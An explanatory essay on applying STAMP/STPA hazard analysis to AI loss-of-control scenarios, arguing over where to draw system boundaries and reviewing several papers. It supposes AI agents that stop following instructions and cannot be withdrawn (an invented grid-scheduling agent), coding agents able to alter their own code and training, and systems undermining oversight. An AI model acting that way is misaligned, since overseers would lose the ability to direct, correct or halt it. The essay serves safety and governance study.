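# Where to draw the system boundary in AI catastrophe scenarios that span whole societies

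## What a system boundary does in hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which engineers work out how a machine or an organisation could harm someone, and what would have to hold to prevent that. They use it for aircraft, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and railways. Any such analysis has to draw a system boundary, which separates the system from its environment. The system is a set of components that act together towards a goal and whose design somebody can change. The environment is everything else, which the analyst takes as given, such as the weather or the town next door.

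The system boundary is harder to draw for AI than for a braking unit, where few people dispute it. In the last few years, safety researchers have started to apply hazard analysis to AI. Many of them worry most about scenarios in which humanity loses control of AI systems, and these involve AI models, the companies that develop them, the firms that use them, markets and governments. Some people conclude that scenarios this large have no usable boundary. Others would draw one around the developer, and a third group would analyse control at several levels, from the laboratory up to the nation. All three groups borrow their vocabulary from engineering, and much of it originated with Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT.

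### Losses, hazards and constraints

A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Death and injury are the obvious cases, but pollution, a leak of secrets or a failed mission can also count. One of Leveson's examples is a spacecraft meant to study an icy moon of an outer planet. Its list of losses includes the possibility that a later mission finds microbes from Earth there and mistakes them for native life. This is a loss because the mission's stakeholders care about it, and they could not have identified it by calculation.

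A hazard comes a step earlier. Leveson defines it as a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions in the environment, will lead to a loss. She writes the relation like this:

hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

The plus sign means "and". If the environmental conditions are missing, there is no loss, and engineers speak of an incident instead.

In Leveson's usage, a hazard is an aircraft flying too close to a mountain, and the mountain is part of the environment, though pilots often call the mountain itself a hazard. The distinction matters because an aircraft designer can do something about the distance but not about the mountain. A hazard also differs from a failure, because a part can break without putting anyone in danger, and a system can drift into a dangerous state while every part works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to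 Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI systems, which can become hazardous even when each AI in them works exactly as its developers trained it to.

The practitioners' handbook for Leveson's method sets three criteria for a hazard:

1. It must be a state or condition of the system, and not a broken part or a fact about the environment. "Brake failure" doesn't qualify, because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Neither does "strong wind".
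2. There must be some worst-case environment in which it leads to a loss. It needn't do so every time. A cloud of toxic gas is the product of a hazard even on a day when the wind carries it away from everyone.
3. It must be a state that the designers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" could lead to a crash, but an aircraft that never flies is no use to anybody.

Applying the third criterion to AI requires a choice about what to treat as normal. A very capable AI system in operation could be considered normal, like an aircraft in flight, or hazardous, like an aircraft too close to a mountain. People who want nobody to build such systems would consider it hazardous. Barrett and colleagues ask how people could keep control given that the systems exist, and leave open whether anyone should train or deploy more capable ones. That is a reasonable way to limit a piece of engineering, but it means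 they choose what to treat as normal before the analysis starts.

Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must satisfy to prevent that hazard. If the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they keep at least that separation. A second kind of constraint applies when prevention fails. If two aircraft do come too close, someone or something must detect it and act to prevent a collision. Neither kind prescribes a particular device. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a constraint for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. It requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. The corresponding hazard is a deployed model whose capabilities or autonomy exceed what its safeguards and oversight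 can handle. The developer, the firm using the model, or a regulator might be responsible for meeting the constraint, and the system boundary determines which of them the analysis can call on.

### How moving the line changes the hazard

Leveson's chemical plant shows this best. Suppose a plant could release toxic gas and kill people who live nearby. Leaving some details aside, three things have to come together for that: a release (R), people within reach of it (P), and wind blowing their way (W). In symbols,

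R ∧ P ∧ W ⇒ loss

where ∧ means "and".

The designer of the plant can change its tanks and valves, but she can't change the wind or keep the town at a distance. Leveson remarks that towns tend to grow towards such plants over the years, since people want to live near their jobs and land beside a smelly factory is cheap. So the designer draws the boundary around the plant, and her hazard is R, the uncontrolled release of chemicals. P and W belong to the environment. Because the definition includes worst-case conditions, she has to assume houses at the fence and a wind blowing towards them.

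The local zoning authority decides what people may build where, but it does not control the plant's valves. If the boundary encloses land use, the hazard is P, housing near the plant. The release is then part of the environment, and the authority has to assume that it will happen one day. The gas, the town and the possible deaths are the same as before. Only the wind is in the environment under both boundaries, because nobody controls it.

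The symbols also show why each party should assume the other will fail to do its part. Preventing either R or P is enough to prevent the loss. But if the designer relaxes, expecting zoning rules to keep people away, and the authority relaxes, trusting the plant's design, both R and P can occur and lead to the loss.

Leveson advises the plant's designers against drawing the boundary around everything and calling the deaths themselves the hazard, because too much of what leads to the deaths is outside their control. The hazard would then be the same as the loss, leaving the designers no earlier state to prevent.

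In Leveson's account, a system is an abstraction, and the person defining it can draw the boundary anywhere. She calls the choice arbitrary but recommends enclosing the conditions related to the loss over which the system's designer has some control, because people do hazard analysis to find things they can change. Designers are likewise responsible for the factors they can control, including requirements that the designers of a larger system have passed down to them.

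A boundary can also be too tight, though. When an automatic door is studied alone, its obvious hazard is closing on someone. In a building, it could also trap people during a fire. On a train, it could also open while the train is moving, and someone who looked only at the door, however carefully, would have no reason to think of that. The train's constraints also conflict, because the doors should open only when the train has stopped at a platform, but passengers need a way out if there is smoke in a tunnel. The boundary therefore affects which hazards the analyst finds, as well as how the analyst words them.

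Leveson's rule leaves room for argument because "some control" is a loose phrase. The chemical plant's designers don't run the evacuation of the town, but Leveson holds that they must give emergency planners the information needed for it, so one could argue either way about whether the evacuation is partly inside the designers' boundary. A bigger worry is that the rule measures control from a designer's position, so it requires a designer. A plant or a train always has one. When a chain of events passes through competing companies and several governments, it's much less obvious whose control an analyst should measure, and a good part of the disagreement about AI comes from this question.

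### Control loops and the four steps of STPA

Leveson calls her accident model STAMP, for System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Its central claim is that losses come from inadequate control and not only from broken parts. Its basic unit is a loop between a controller and the process it acts on. The controller may be a person, an organisation or a machine.

In an airliner, for example, the controller of the automatic brakes is a computer that should apply them once the aircraft has landed. It holds a process model, which is a record of whether the aircraft has landed. Feedback from sensors, such as switches that register weight on the wheels, keeps this record up to date. A control algorithm determines what the computer does in each state. When the record changes to "landed", the computer sends a control action (brake) to the wheels, the wheels slow down, and sensors report the wheel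 speed to the computer as new feedback. If a switch wrongly registers a landing, the computer may brake during take-off because its process model is wrong, even though the brakes and the program are working properly.

Loops like this combine into a control structure, a hierarchy of controllers ordered by authority, with control actions going down and feedback going up. Here, the crew supervises the brake computer, and air traffic control directs the crew.

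Control differs from both obedience and influence, which matters a good deal when the controllers are companies and governments. An arrow from a regulator down to a company means that the regulator has a channel for giving it orders. The company may not obey, and much of the analysis examines what happens when it doesn't. Control in this sense involves choosing actions to achieve a goal, and usually also watching the process and being able to step in. A pilot who declares an emergency, for example, has influence without control, because he or she can get air traffic control to clear the runway but has no authority over the controllers in the tower.

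STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on this model. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to advanced AI and recommends starting early, while a design is still cheap to change, though analysts can also use the method on systems already in service. It has four steps:

1. Define the purpose. The analysts settle which losses they want to prevent, what the system is and where its boundary runs, and then list the hazards and the safety constraints.
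2. Model the control structure. For AI, the controllers in it can be people, teams, ordinary programs or agents built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots).
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe because the controller fails to give it, because the controller gives it in the wrong circumstances, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long.
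4. Build loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might do any of this. Perhaps the feedback was late, or the process model was wrong. Scenarios also cover the case where the controller gives the right command and nobody carries it out.

Analysts draw the system boundary in the first step, and the other three steps use it. If they leave a government ministry outside the boundary, it won't appear in the control structure as a controller, and nobody will ask in step three what happens if it acts too late. Analysts can revise their earlier work. For instance, an unsafe action that leads to none of the listed hazards is a sign that the list is missing one, and they can go back and add it. But they can only notice this about a controller they included, so a badly placed boundary is harder to catch than a badly worded hazard.

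### What "loss of control" means

In STAMP, loss of control is an everyday event. As Barrett and colleagues put it, a system that leaves the bounds of its safety constraints is one over which control has been lost, and two aircraft that come too close would be enough. Writers on AI usually mean something much larger. The phrase now has official standing too: Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds it in California's Senate Bill 53, in the European Union's code for AI developers and in the safety policies of some of the leading companies. (Apollo Research is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.)

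In the European code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), loss of control covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the code is a voluntary framework under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, and providers of general-purpose models can adopt it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signing up is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

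The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a loss of control scenario differently, as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition, which Barrett and colleagues quote, spoke of "no clear path to regaining control". The newer definition clearly includes a system that people could still switch off, but only at extreme cost.

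The two definitions differ in severity and, for a hazard analyst, also in scope. The European one concerns people's control of a model, which a provider can at least examine in its own product. The other definition's phrase, "anyone's control", covers every company and government that might intervene, and no provider can check that from inside its own company. Each text makes some system boundaries look more natural than others, though neither was written to draw one.

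The word "environment" can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that would have to be present, which are an AI system's capabilities to undermine control, its propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The deployment environment is the use to which people put the system, along with the technical and institutional setting. The possible damage depends on how critical that setting is, an energy grid being one example, and on the system's access and permissions. As with the houses near the chemical plant, whether any of this is environment in Leveson's sense depends on the company's role. It is not for the firm that grants the permissions, because that firm is designing it, but it may well be for a developer who sells a model and never sees where it ends up.

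Barrett and colleagues report two views on whether loss of control is a hazard or a loss. On the more common view, it is a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. On the other, it is a harm in itself, whatever follows. Leveson's framework allows either, because stakeholders choose the losses, but one analysis can't treat the same event as both without making the distinction useless. A workable compromise is to count the lasting loss of human control as a loss, and the earlier state, in which people can't direct a system but could still recover, as a hazard.

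The scenarios also differ in speed. Some researchers picture a powerful system suddenly escaping from its developer's laboratory, while others picture humanity slowly losing power as societies come to depend on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. Its section on loss of control deals with the active kind. Experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are. Some find them implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously.

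### An invented example: the electricity schedulers

This made-up case deliberately mixes the two speeds. Several companies supply a country with electricity. Each has to schedule its load, arranging hour by hour when large customers and equipment draw power so that demand doesn't exceed supply. One company gives this job to an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself instead of only answering questions. The agent, which comes from a single developer, does the job well and the company's costs fall, so its rivals adopt the same agent, one after another, to keep up. The state never formally decides to depend on the agent, but after some years the state's plans for the power supply assume that scheduling will keep working as it does now, and no company keeps another method ready to run.

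Then the agent stops following instructions, though the power is still on. The companies, the developer and the government can no longer direct it, and nobody can withdraw it without causing a blackout. This meets the European definition, because people can no longer reliably direct the model. It plausibly also meets the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if a national blackout counts as an extremely costly way of regaining control. Nobody has been hurt so far. Whether anyone will be depends partly on conditions that nobody in the scenario designed, such as how cold the winter is.

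## The case that society-wide scenarios have no usable boundary

In the electricity example, it's hard to say whose job it would be to prevent a blackout. The developer can retrain the agent but can't make the companies keep a backup. Each company can keep a backup, but its rivals don't have to pay for one. The government could require backups, but it never decided to depend on the agent and may not have noticed that it does. A hazard analyst needs a system whose design somebody can change, and here nobody can change the whole system.

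One can turn this difficulty into an argument that hazard analysis doesn't apply to such scenarios:

1. Every hazard analysis needs a system boundary.
2. The boundary should enclose what the system's designers can change.
3. Society-wide scenarios depend on markets, rival firms and states, which no designer controls.
4. If a scenario depends on things that no designer controls, no boundary is of any use for analysing it.
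5. So nobody can analyse society-wide scenarios as hazards.

This argument is a reconstruction. Several critics of general-purpose AI make similar-sounding claims, but none of those discussed below combines these premises, and most are worried about something else. The argument needs line 4, which is easy to leave out because it sounds like a repetition of line 2.

The conclusion also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that a society-wide loss of control is not an engineering hazard at all, and hazard analysis cannot help with it. The weak version is that no single analysis covers the scenario, though several together might. If the strong version is right, a regulator who asks a developer for a hazard analysis of such a scenario will get only paperwork and perhaps false reassurance. If only the weak version is right, the regulator should ask the developer, the power companies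 and the grid authority for an analysis each, and check that someone covers whatever those analyses leave out.

### Unbounded uses and unbounded actors

An AI system is unbounded in its uses when nobody has settled what people will use it for. A scenario is unbounded in its actors when its events involve an open-ended list of organisations, none of which is in charge of the rest. Either can occur without the other. The staff of one hospital might use a general chatbot in thousands of ways, but a single management is responsible for all of them. The electricity agent has only one use, scheduling load, and the difficulty comes from the number of organisations involved. Published criticism is mostly about unbounded uses.

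*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, gives the most detailed version of this case. It borrows the term "operational design domain" from automated driving, where it means a description of the conditions in which the designers intend a system to work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city roads or in a storm, so calling it safe means little without stating the conditions. Nobody has stated them for general models that handle text, images and other inputs. Khlaaf concludes that this has made evaluating their risk "intractable", because they have so many applications, each with its own risks.

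Khlaaf thinks such models can be analysed through a separate risk assessment for each intended use, which amounts to the weak conclusion applied to uses. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for a generic vehicle. She thinks insisting on evaluating a general model for every conceivable task first would be as unproductive as trying to certify one. For each use, assessors consider the field of application, the people involved (from end users to those who label the training data), how harm could arise, which groups it could affect and which assets are at stake. They can't copy the results from one field to another, because even a shared risk may have different sources and consequences in each.

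Her remedy would help less with the electricity scenario. Each company could carefully assess the agent for load scheduling and find that its neighbours would cover any shortfall if the agent failed. That finding would no longer hold once the neighbours used the same agent. Khlaaf also stresses that harm can come from a system that works as its designers intended, and the country came to depend on the agent because it did its job well for years. Khlaaf encourages assessors to extend her list, so they could add a category for what other companies are doing, but only if someone thought of it.

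Gebru and Torres go further in a 2024 paper that mainly traces the ideas behind the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the eugenics tradition. They describe AGI as an imagined system with more intelligence than anything people have seen. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they accept that standard engineering principles work for systems with specific applications, but argue that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, quotes them describing the systems that companies already sell on the way to AGI as "unscoped and thus unsafe". If a company presents a system as able to do any task, testers can't design tests that would show what people should and shouldn't use it for.

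Gebru and Torres also object to the scope of the system. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols, which would be odd advice if they thought the main obstacle was the number of companies or states. The "thus" in their phrase is also open to doubt. Without a scope, nobody can give a general assurance that a system is safe, but some of its uses may still be safe, and the firm that deploys it can set a scope that the developer didn't. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adds that there is no agreed definition of AGI and that its sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating it as more uniform than it is. Some versions of the goal may be specific enough to test even if others are too vague. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gives similar advice without discussing the history of eugenics, and asks researchers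 to be specific about their engineering and societal goals.

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology is the critic whose vocabulary is closest to hazard analysis, and he draws directly on Leveson. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responds to the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. Dobbe objects that the report's glossary defines a system as AI models combined with components such as interfaces and filters, and leaves out the users and the organisation around them. In his view this sets "a limited system boundary" and so excludes remedies such as protocols, training requirements and bans. His objection that the boundary is too narrow suggests he thinks a wider one can be drawn.

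Two of Dobbe's other phrases sound more sweeping. One is the "curse of flexibility", an idea from software safety. Engineers who build physical machines are limited by the strength of their materials. Programmers have no such limit, so they make their designs ever more flexible and complex, and under commercial pressure they tend to patch problems instead of redesigning the system. Eventually they are limited by how much people can understand. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, because even its developers know little about how large models work inside. Companies also build products on top of other companies' models, which further separates the programmers from the people who know the setting where the product will run.

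The other phrase is the heading of his conclusion, where he calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. The text under the heading is milder. He asks whether such systems are fundamentally unsafe and answers "In some ways, yes", because making a system more general brings it into more complex domains, which have their own sources of hazard. For many safety-critical settings he would prefer simpler models that engineers can analyse. He worries about generality of use, and he proposes widening the boundary to include people and organisations.

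Some organisations already seem to act on this worry. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that organisations making consequential predictions, such as those about crime or child maltreatment, mostly use simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety is a major reason, it says, because testers struggle to anticipate all the conditions in which people might use a more complex model. But each organisation chooses for itself, and competition could weaken its caution, as it did among the electricity companies.

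### Testing the premises

The critics' case about uses therefore gives little support to an argument about actors, which has to stand on its own premises.

A hazard analysis needs a boundary, because a hazard is by definition a state of a system. But this applies to each analysis, and doesn't require a single boundary around the whole scenario. Two people can analyse the same chain of events with different boundaries, as the designer of the chemical plant and the zoning authority did.

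The premise about what designers can change is a stricter version of Leveson's rule, which requires only *some* control. The argument depends on something nearer to full control, since otherwise a regulator who can fine a company might already have enough control over it for an analysis. But full control is too strict a standard even inside a laboratory. As Khlaaf points out, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. If designers could include only what they fully control, a developer's own model would fall outside the boundary, and hazard analysis would be impossible even for a spam filter.

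Engineers can also build safe systems around parts they can't make dependable. Dobbe's example is AI weather prediction in aviation. The predictions are sometimes wrong, but real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden weather changes, so a wrong prediction needn't endanger the aircraft.

The premise that no designer controls the markets, firms and states could mean that no single designer controls all of them, which is plainly true. It could also mean that nobody has any useful control over any of them, which is much more doubtful, since boards direct firms and governments set many of the rules for markets. How far that control reaches when firms compete and states are rivals is a large separate question, but the strong conclusion needs something like the second reading.

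The chemical plant is a counterexample to the remaining step, from "no designer controls all of it" to "no boundary is of any use". Nobody controlled the gas, the town and the wind together, but the designer and the zoning authority could each do a useful analysis because each could prevent a condition necessary for the loss.

Someone defending the argument has a good answer to this. The plant's designer controls the only plant in the story, while an AI developer controls one model among several that could play the same part. Suppose that *n* developers sell comparable scheduling agents. Let Aᵢ mean that the electricity companies come to rely on developer *i*'s agent and it then stops following instructions, and let B mean that the country has no other way to schedule its electricity. Leaving the weather aside,

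(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ … ∨ Aₙ) ∧ B ⇒ loss

where ∨ means "or". Developer 1 can prevent A₁ by building a better agent, or by refusing to sell to electricity companies at all. But then the companies may buy from developer 2, and A₂ would be enough for the loss. At the chemical plant, the designer could prevent the loss alone. Here, no developer can do so unless all the others take precautions too.

Unlike the A terms, B is the same condition whichever agent fails. A government that required a backup, and checked that it worked, could prevent B without knowing anything about the developers. Rival developers are therefore a serious obstacle to an analysis that draws its boundary around one developer, but much less of one if the boundary encloses the power sector. The strong conclusion would follow only if every condition for the loss were like the A terms, with many organisations able to bring it about and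 nobody able to restrain them all. Some global scenarios may be like that, but the electricity scenario isn't, so there the premises support only the weak conclusion.

Even the weak conclusion counts against trying to settle the boundary with one document. Separate analyses can each be correct and still leave a gap between them, as happened with the companies that relied on their neighbours.

### Endless scenarios and short lists of hazards

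Another argument for the strong conclusion starts from the number of scenarios. The electricity agent might stop following instructions because of a fault, an attack, a change of ownership at the developer, or aims of its own. Each scenario branches further depending on how companies and ministries respond. Nobody could write them all down, and an analysis that leaves most of them out might not seem worth much.

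Safety researchers had a similar dispute long before the current worries about AI. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems make accidents inevitable. Their parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can readily understand, which he called interactive complexity. The parts are also tightly coupled, so a change in one quickly affects many others. He concluded that people shouldn't build such systems where an accident would be extremely serious.

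Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that these two features increase risk but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They grant that engineers usually can't predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argue that a thorough hazard analysis can still prevent "whole classes of potential accidents". Engineers can also often limit the damage without knowing the cause, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

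There are far fewer hazards than scenarios. The STPA Handbook suggests about seven to ten system-level hazards at most, and analysts with more than that can combine some. For the electricity supply, one hazard might be that the country can't schedule its load without one particular agent, whether because of a fault, an attack or a change of ownership. The corresponding constraint is that the country must always be able to schedule its load without that agent, and engineers can work on this before anyone knows which scenario will occur.

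They would still have to choose how to meet the constraint. Dulac and colleagues think Perrow went wrong by considering only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding spare parts or protective devices. They agree with him that redundancy adds complexity and can itself cause accidents. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or decouple its parts. Dulac and colleagues credit much of the safety of air traffic control to decoupling. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors with carefully controlled handovers, and controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. In the electricity case, adding a standby scheduler would be redundancy, and limiting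 how many companies may rely on the same agent would be decoupling.

A short list of hazards isn't always useful, though, because analysts can shorten any list by wording it vaguely. The single hazard "people can no longer direct AI systems" covers every scenario, but it's nearly the same as the loss, and Leveson warns against defining hazards so close to the loss that no earlier state is left to prevent. A better test is whether an identifiable person or organisation could meet the matching constraint. A grid authority, for example, could limit reliance on one agent, but it's hard to say who could meet a constraint that humanity must stay in control.

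Decoupling also has drawbacks, because tightly coupled, complex designs often allow more functions and greater efficiency, which Dulac and colleagues note is why designers choose them. How much function and efficiency to give up for safety is partly a moral and political question, which engineers can inform but can't answer. This trade-off can be hard even when one agency is in charge, as with the Space Shuttle. NASA's budget and goals could shift with politics, and pressure to launch more often left less time for maintenance and testing. Engineers could analyse the Shuttle's hazards, but they couldn't make the agency put safety ahead of the launch schedule. Even knowing that there are only ten hazards, rival companies may have nobody above them to make the trade-off. The first company to decouple would then bear the losses itself, while everyone shared the benefit.

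### Safety problems outside engineering

Suppose the strong conclusion is right about some scenarios, such as a contest between states in which nobody can restrain either side. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives a reason to still count these as safety problems, even if they are also matters of politics. The paper compares several conceptions of the field, two of which matter here. On the Safety Conception, research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. On the Engineering Conception, it belongs to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks.

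Defenders of the Safety Conception point out that the Engineering Conception would exclude much work that aims to reduce harm. One of their examples is a proposal to license AI models according to the computing power developers use to train them. It can count as safety research even if nobody has drawn a boundary or listed a hazard. So a scenario that isn't an engineering hazard may still be a safety problem.

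This matters outside philosophy because how people define a field affects which research gets priority and which experts policymakers consult. If governments treated AI safety as a branch of engineering, and also accepted that society-wide scenarios are beyond engineering, they might consult no experts about those scenarios.

This reply considerably weakens the strong conclusion but doesn't refute it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field, and they don't claim that hazard analysis works on a market or that licensing would prevent a catastrophe. But they describe safety engineering broadly, as the study of engineered systems together with the environments in which people develop and deploy them, and those environments can include social arrangements as well as machines. A defender of the strong conclusion would have to explain why engineers can study a company's management but not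 the market it competes in.

Their own definition also leaves out questions about power and legitimacy, which they say don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Gradual loss of control raises such questions. A country might hand over one decision after another to AI systems while essential services keep running and nobody gets hurt. Stakeholders can still count this as a loss, but a hazard analysis can't establish whether they are right to object or who should have had a say in each decision.

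## The case for drawing the boundary around the developer

An analyst who accepts that a boundary can be useful even when nobody controls the whole scenario still has to choose one. The company that builds the AI model is the obvious candidate. It has managers who can give orders, staff who know how the model works, and records that an outsider could ask to see. It also fits Leveson's rule well, because a developer has some control over nearly everything inside its own organisation.

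In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Aurelio Carlucci and three co-authors argue for drawing the system boundary at the edge of the developer's organisation. They study a leading AI company that uses a coding agent internally to write software for its own systems. They chose this setting because such an agent may be able to change the company's code and computers, and possibly the processes that train and test it. They use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm to the company or to society.

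Their list of losses is narrower than that definition. It covers six things the company's own leadership would find unacceptable: losing intellectual property, breaking its own ethical standards or safety policies, and losing reputation, revenue, legal standing, or human control over its own infrastructure and code. It doesn't include deaths or a country losing control of its power supply. Carlucci and colleagues concede that this "appears to understate the stakes". They answer that society is a separate stakeholder at a higher level, with its own system that receives the outputs of the developer's system. If someone steals a model, the developer has suffered a loss, while society has acquired a liability because the model may now spread without anyone controlling it, though the harm hasn't happened yet. They think mixing the two levels would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse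 to produce actionable requirements.

Carlucci and colleagues' figures give some support to their claim about diffuseness. Their STPA covers only three controllers (a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent) and seven control actions, yet it produced about 250 loss scenarios. The scenarios were too detailed to work with, so the researchers merged them into roughly thirty general types. A language model drafted the scenarios, so the number may partly reflect how easily such models produce text. Still, if analyzing one coding agent in one company produces this many scenarios, an analysis that added competitors and ministries at the same level of detail would be very hard to use. The researchers didn't try a wider analysis for comparison, so their claim is plausible but untested.

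### Gaps in the public record

A better test of the narrow boundary is whether it leads to requirements somebody can meet. No leading developer publishes a single document setting out who controls what, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic laboratory, using the companies' safety frameworks and risk reports as well as enacted law. They assumed the laboratory follows standard industry practices, but recorded a gap wherever they couldn't tell from the sources who was responsible for something.

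They then applied STPA and two other methods. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is used to find missing or inconsistent responsibilities in a plan for how an organisation will run. FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) is used to assess whether ordinary variations in work could combine to create danger even when nothing has failed.

They also considered estimating probabilities, but there is no accepted way to divide loss of control into steps, no past catastrophes to count, and no mature test of a model's propensity to cause one.

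The governance findings come from STECA. Carlucci and colleagues built a model of the control structure with 21 rows, each of which records a controller, its control action, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The published documents describe technical protections in some detail but have much less about who sets policy and who coordinates the different teams. Four control actions have no named owner:

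1. maintaining the policy on which sensitive internal resources the model may use;
2. assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it;
3. pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model when confidence in it falls;
4. reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California's Senate Bill 53 already requires the risk assessment and the summaries, so outsiders should be able to check who does them.

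Carlucci and colleagues also report that the documents name a senior safety officer who can expand deployment, by authorising temporary internal use of an AI model before a full audit, but nobody with a matching power to contract it. Elsewhere in their own model, however, the same officer's decisions about scaling include restricting the scope of deployment. The narrower gap is that the public record doesn't identify who can pull back an AI model that people are already using, which is probably the more urgent power in an emergency.

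None of this shows that the companies lack such people. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the owners may exist without the public knowing. The laboratory is also a composite, so its gaps needn't match those of any real company. In a second pass, they compared their requirements with operational research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reporting, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. They treat every unknown as something developers should disclose. They also want regulators to ask for regular figures on how well controls are working, with sensitive details going only to a designated auditor.

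These results are good evidence for the narrow boundary. A company could name an owner for each of the four actions next week, without a treaty or its competitors' agreement. A finding that humanity has no plan for pausing AI might be more alarming, but it would be much harder to identify who should act on it.

The FRAM results show a limitation of drawing the boundary around the developer. Carlucci and colleagues describe how several of a company's internal policies could loosen together over months because they all respond to the same pressures, including pressure for productivity. Some of that pressure presumably comes from competitors, who are outside the boundary. The company can watch for the loosening and correct it, but the analysis does not consider whether anyone could reduce the pressure.

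### Lines along the path from data to use

An analyst might instead choose a narrow system around a single operator rather than the developer's organisation, as Barrett and colleagues do. In their hypothetical example, a national intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read the chats of terrorism suspects and flag any bomb plots. A messaging company supplies the chats under a legal order. Human controllers at the agency check samples of what the agent flags and what it ignores, and can change its settings or take it out of use. The hazard is a bomb threat that nobody has identified, and the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area.

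That loss happens to people outside the agency. Leveson likewise draws the boundary around the chemical plant, though the people who may die live in the town. A narrow boundary therefore doesn't require a narrow list of losses. Carlucci and colleagues could have kept the developer as their system and added public deaths to their list, and the hazards would still be states of the developer's own organisation. They might reply that the path from a laboratory's code to a death is too long for the developer to trace. That may be true in some cases, but it's a reason to doubt particular links between hazards and losses, not to leave out society's losses altogether, as they propose. Their argument supports drawing the boundary around the developer better than it supports counting only the developer's losses.

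Barrett and colleagues are open about how much their choice excludes. They analyse one simple loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI, and they consider only the period when the system is in operation. They say that they have not yet fully addressed:

- systems with several AI agents;
- systems that improve themselves or modify their own training;
- systems in which no single controller exists;
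- controllers that combine people and AI.

They also leave out harmful interactions between separate systems, as well as people who try to subvert control. Management and regulators appear only as a source of the safety constraints that the human controller applies.

The electricity scenario has at least three of the features they exclude: each company runs its own copy of the agent, regulators sit above the companies, and no single controller directs them all. Even so, their framework would identify part of the problem. One of the causes they list is that controllers know they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to because revenue or an essential service depends on it. A power company could find that cause by examining itself, but it would not learn that neighbouring companies had the same difficulty.

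Another possibility is to draw several boundaries along the path from collecting data to using the finished product, as Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) do in *From Silos to Systems*. (Dobbe also objects to system boundaries that leave out users and organisations.) They applied STPA to three kinds of system: one that gives early warning of sepsis in premature babies, one that automates insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They divided each into three parts, such as data collection, model development and use, guided partly by where the people involved said they could make real decisions. They didn't draw a boundary around the model alone, because developers choose the data and the design but have limited control over what the model learns.

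The image generators were the hardest case, because people can use them for almost anything. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they drew the boundary around making and publishing one particular output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, people choose the prompt, set the safety filters and decide whether to publish. This is a practical answer to Khlaaf's worry about unbounded uses, but only because it limits the analysis to one use.

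Dividing the path this way also helps analysts trace harm to a cause. If the sepsis warning contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the analyst can ask whether the data lacked something, the developers trained the model badly, or the doctor misunderstood the alert. The answer may be a combination, which the analyst can see from the links between the parts. Each of these questions leads to someone in the hospital or on the development team. Rismani and colleagues note that their boundaries did not explicitly focus on governance, inside or outside the company, though some internal rules appeared in their diagrams.

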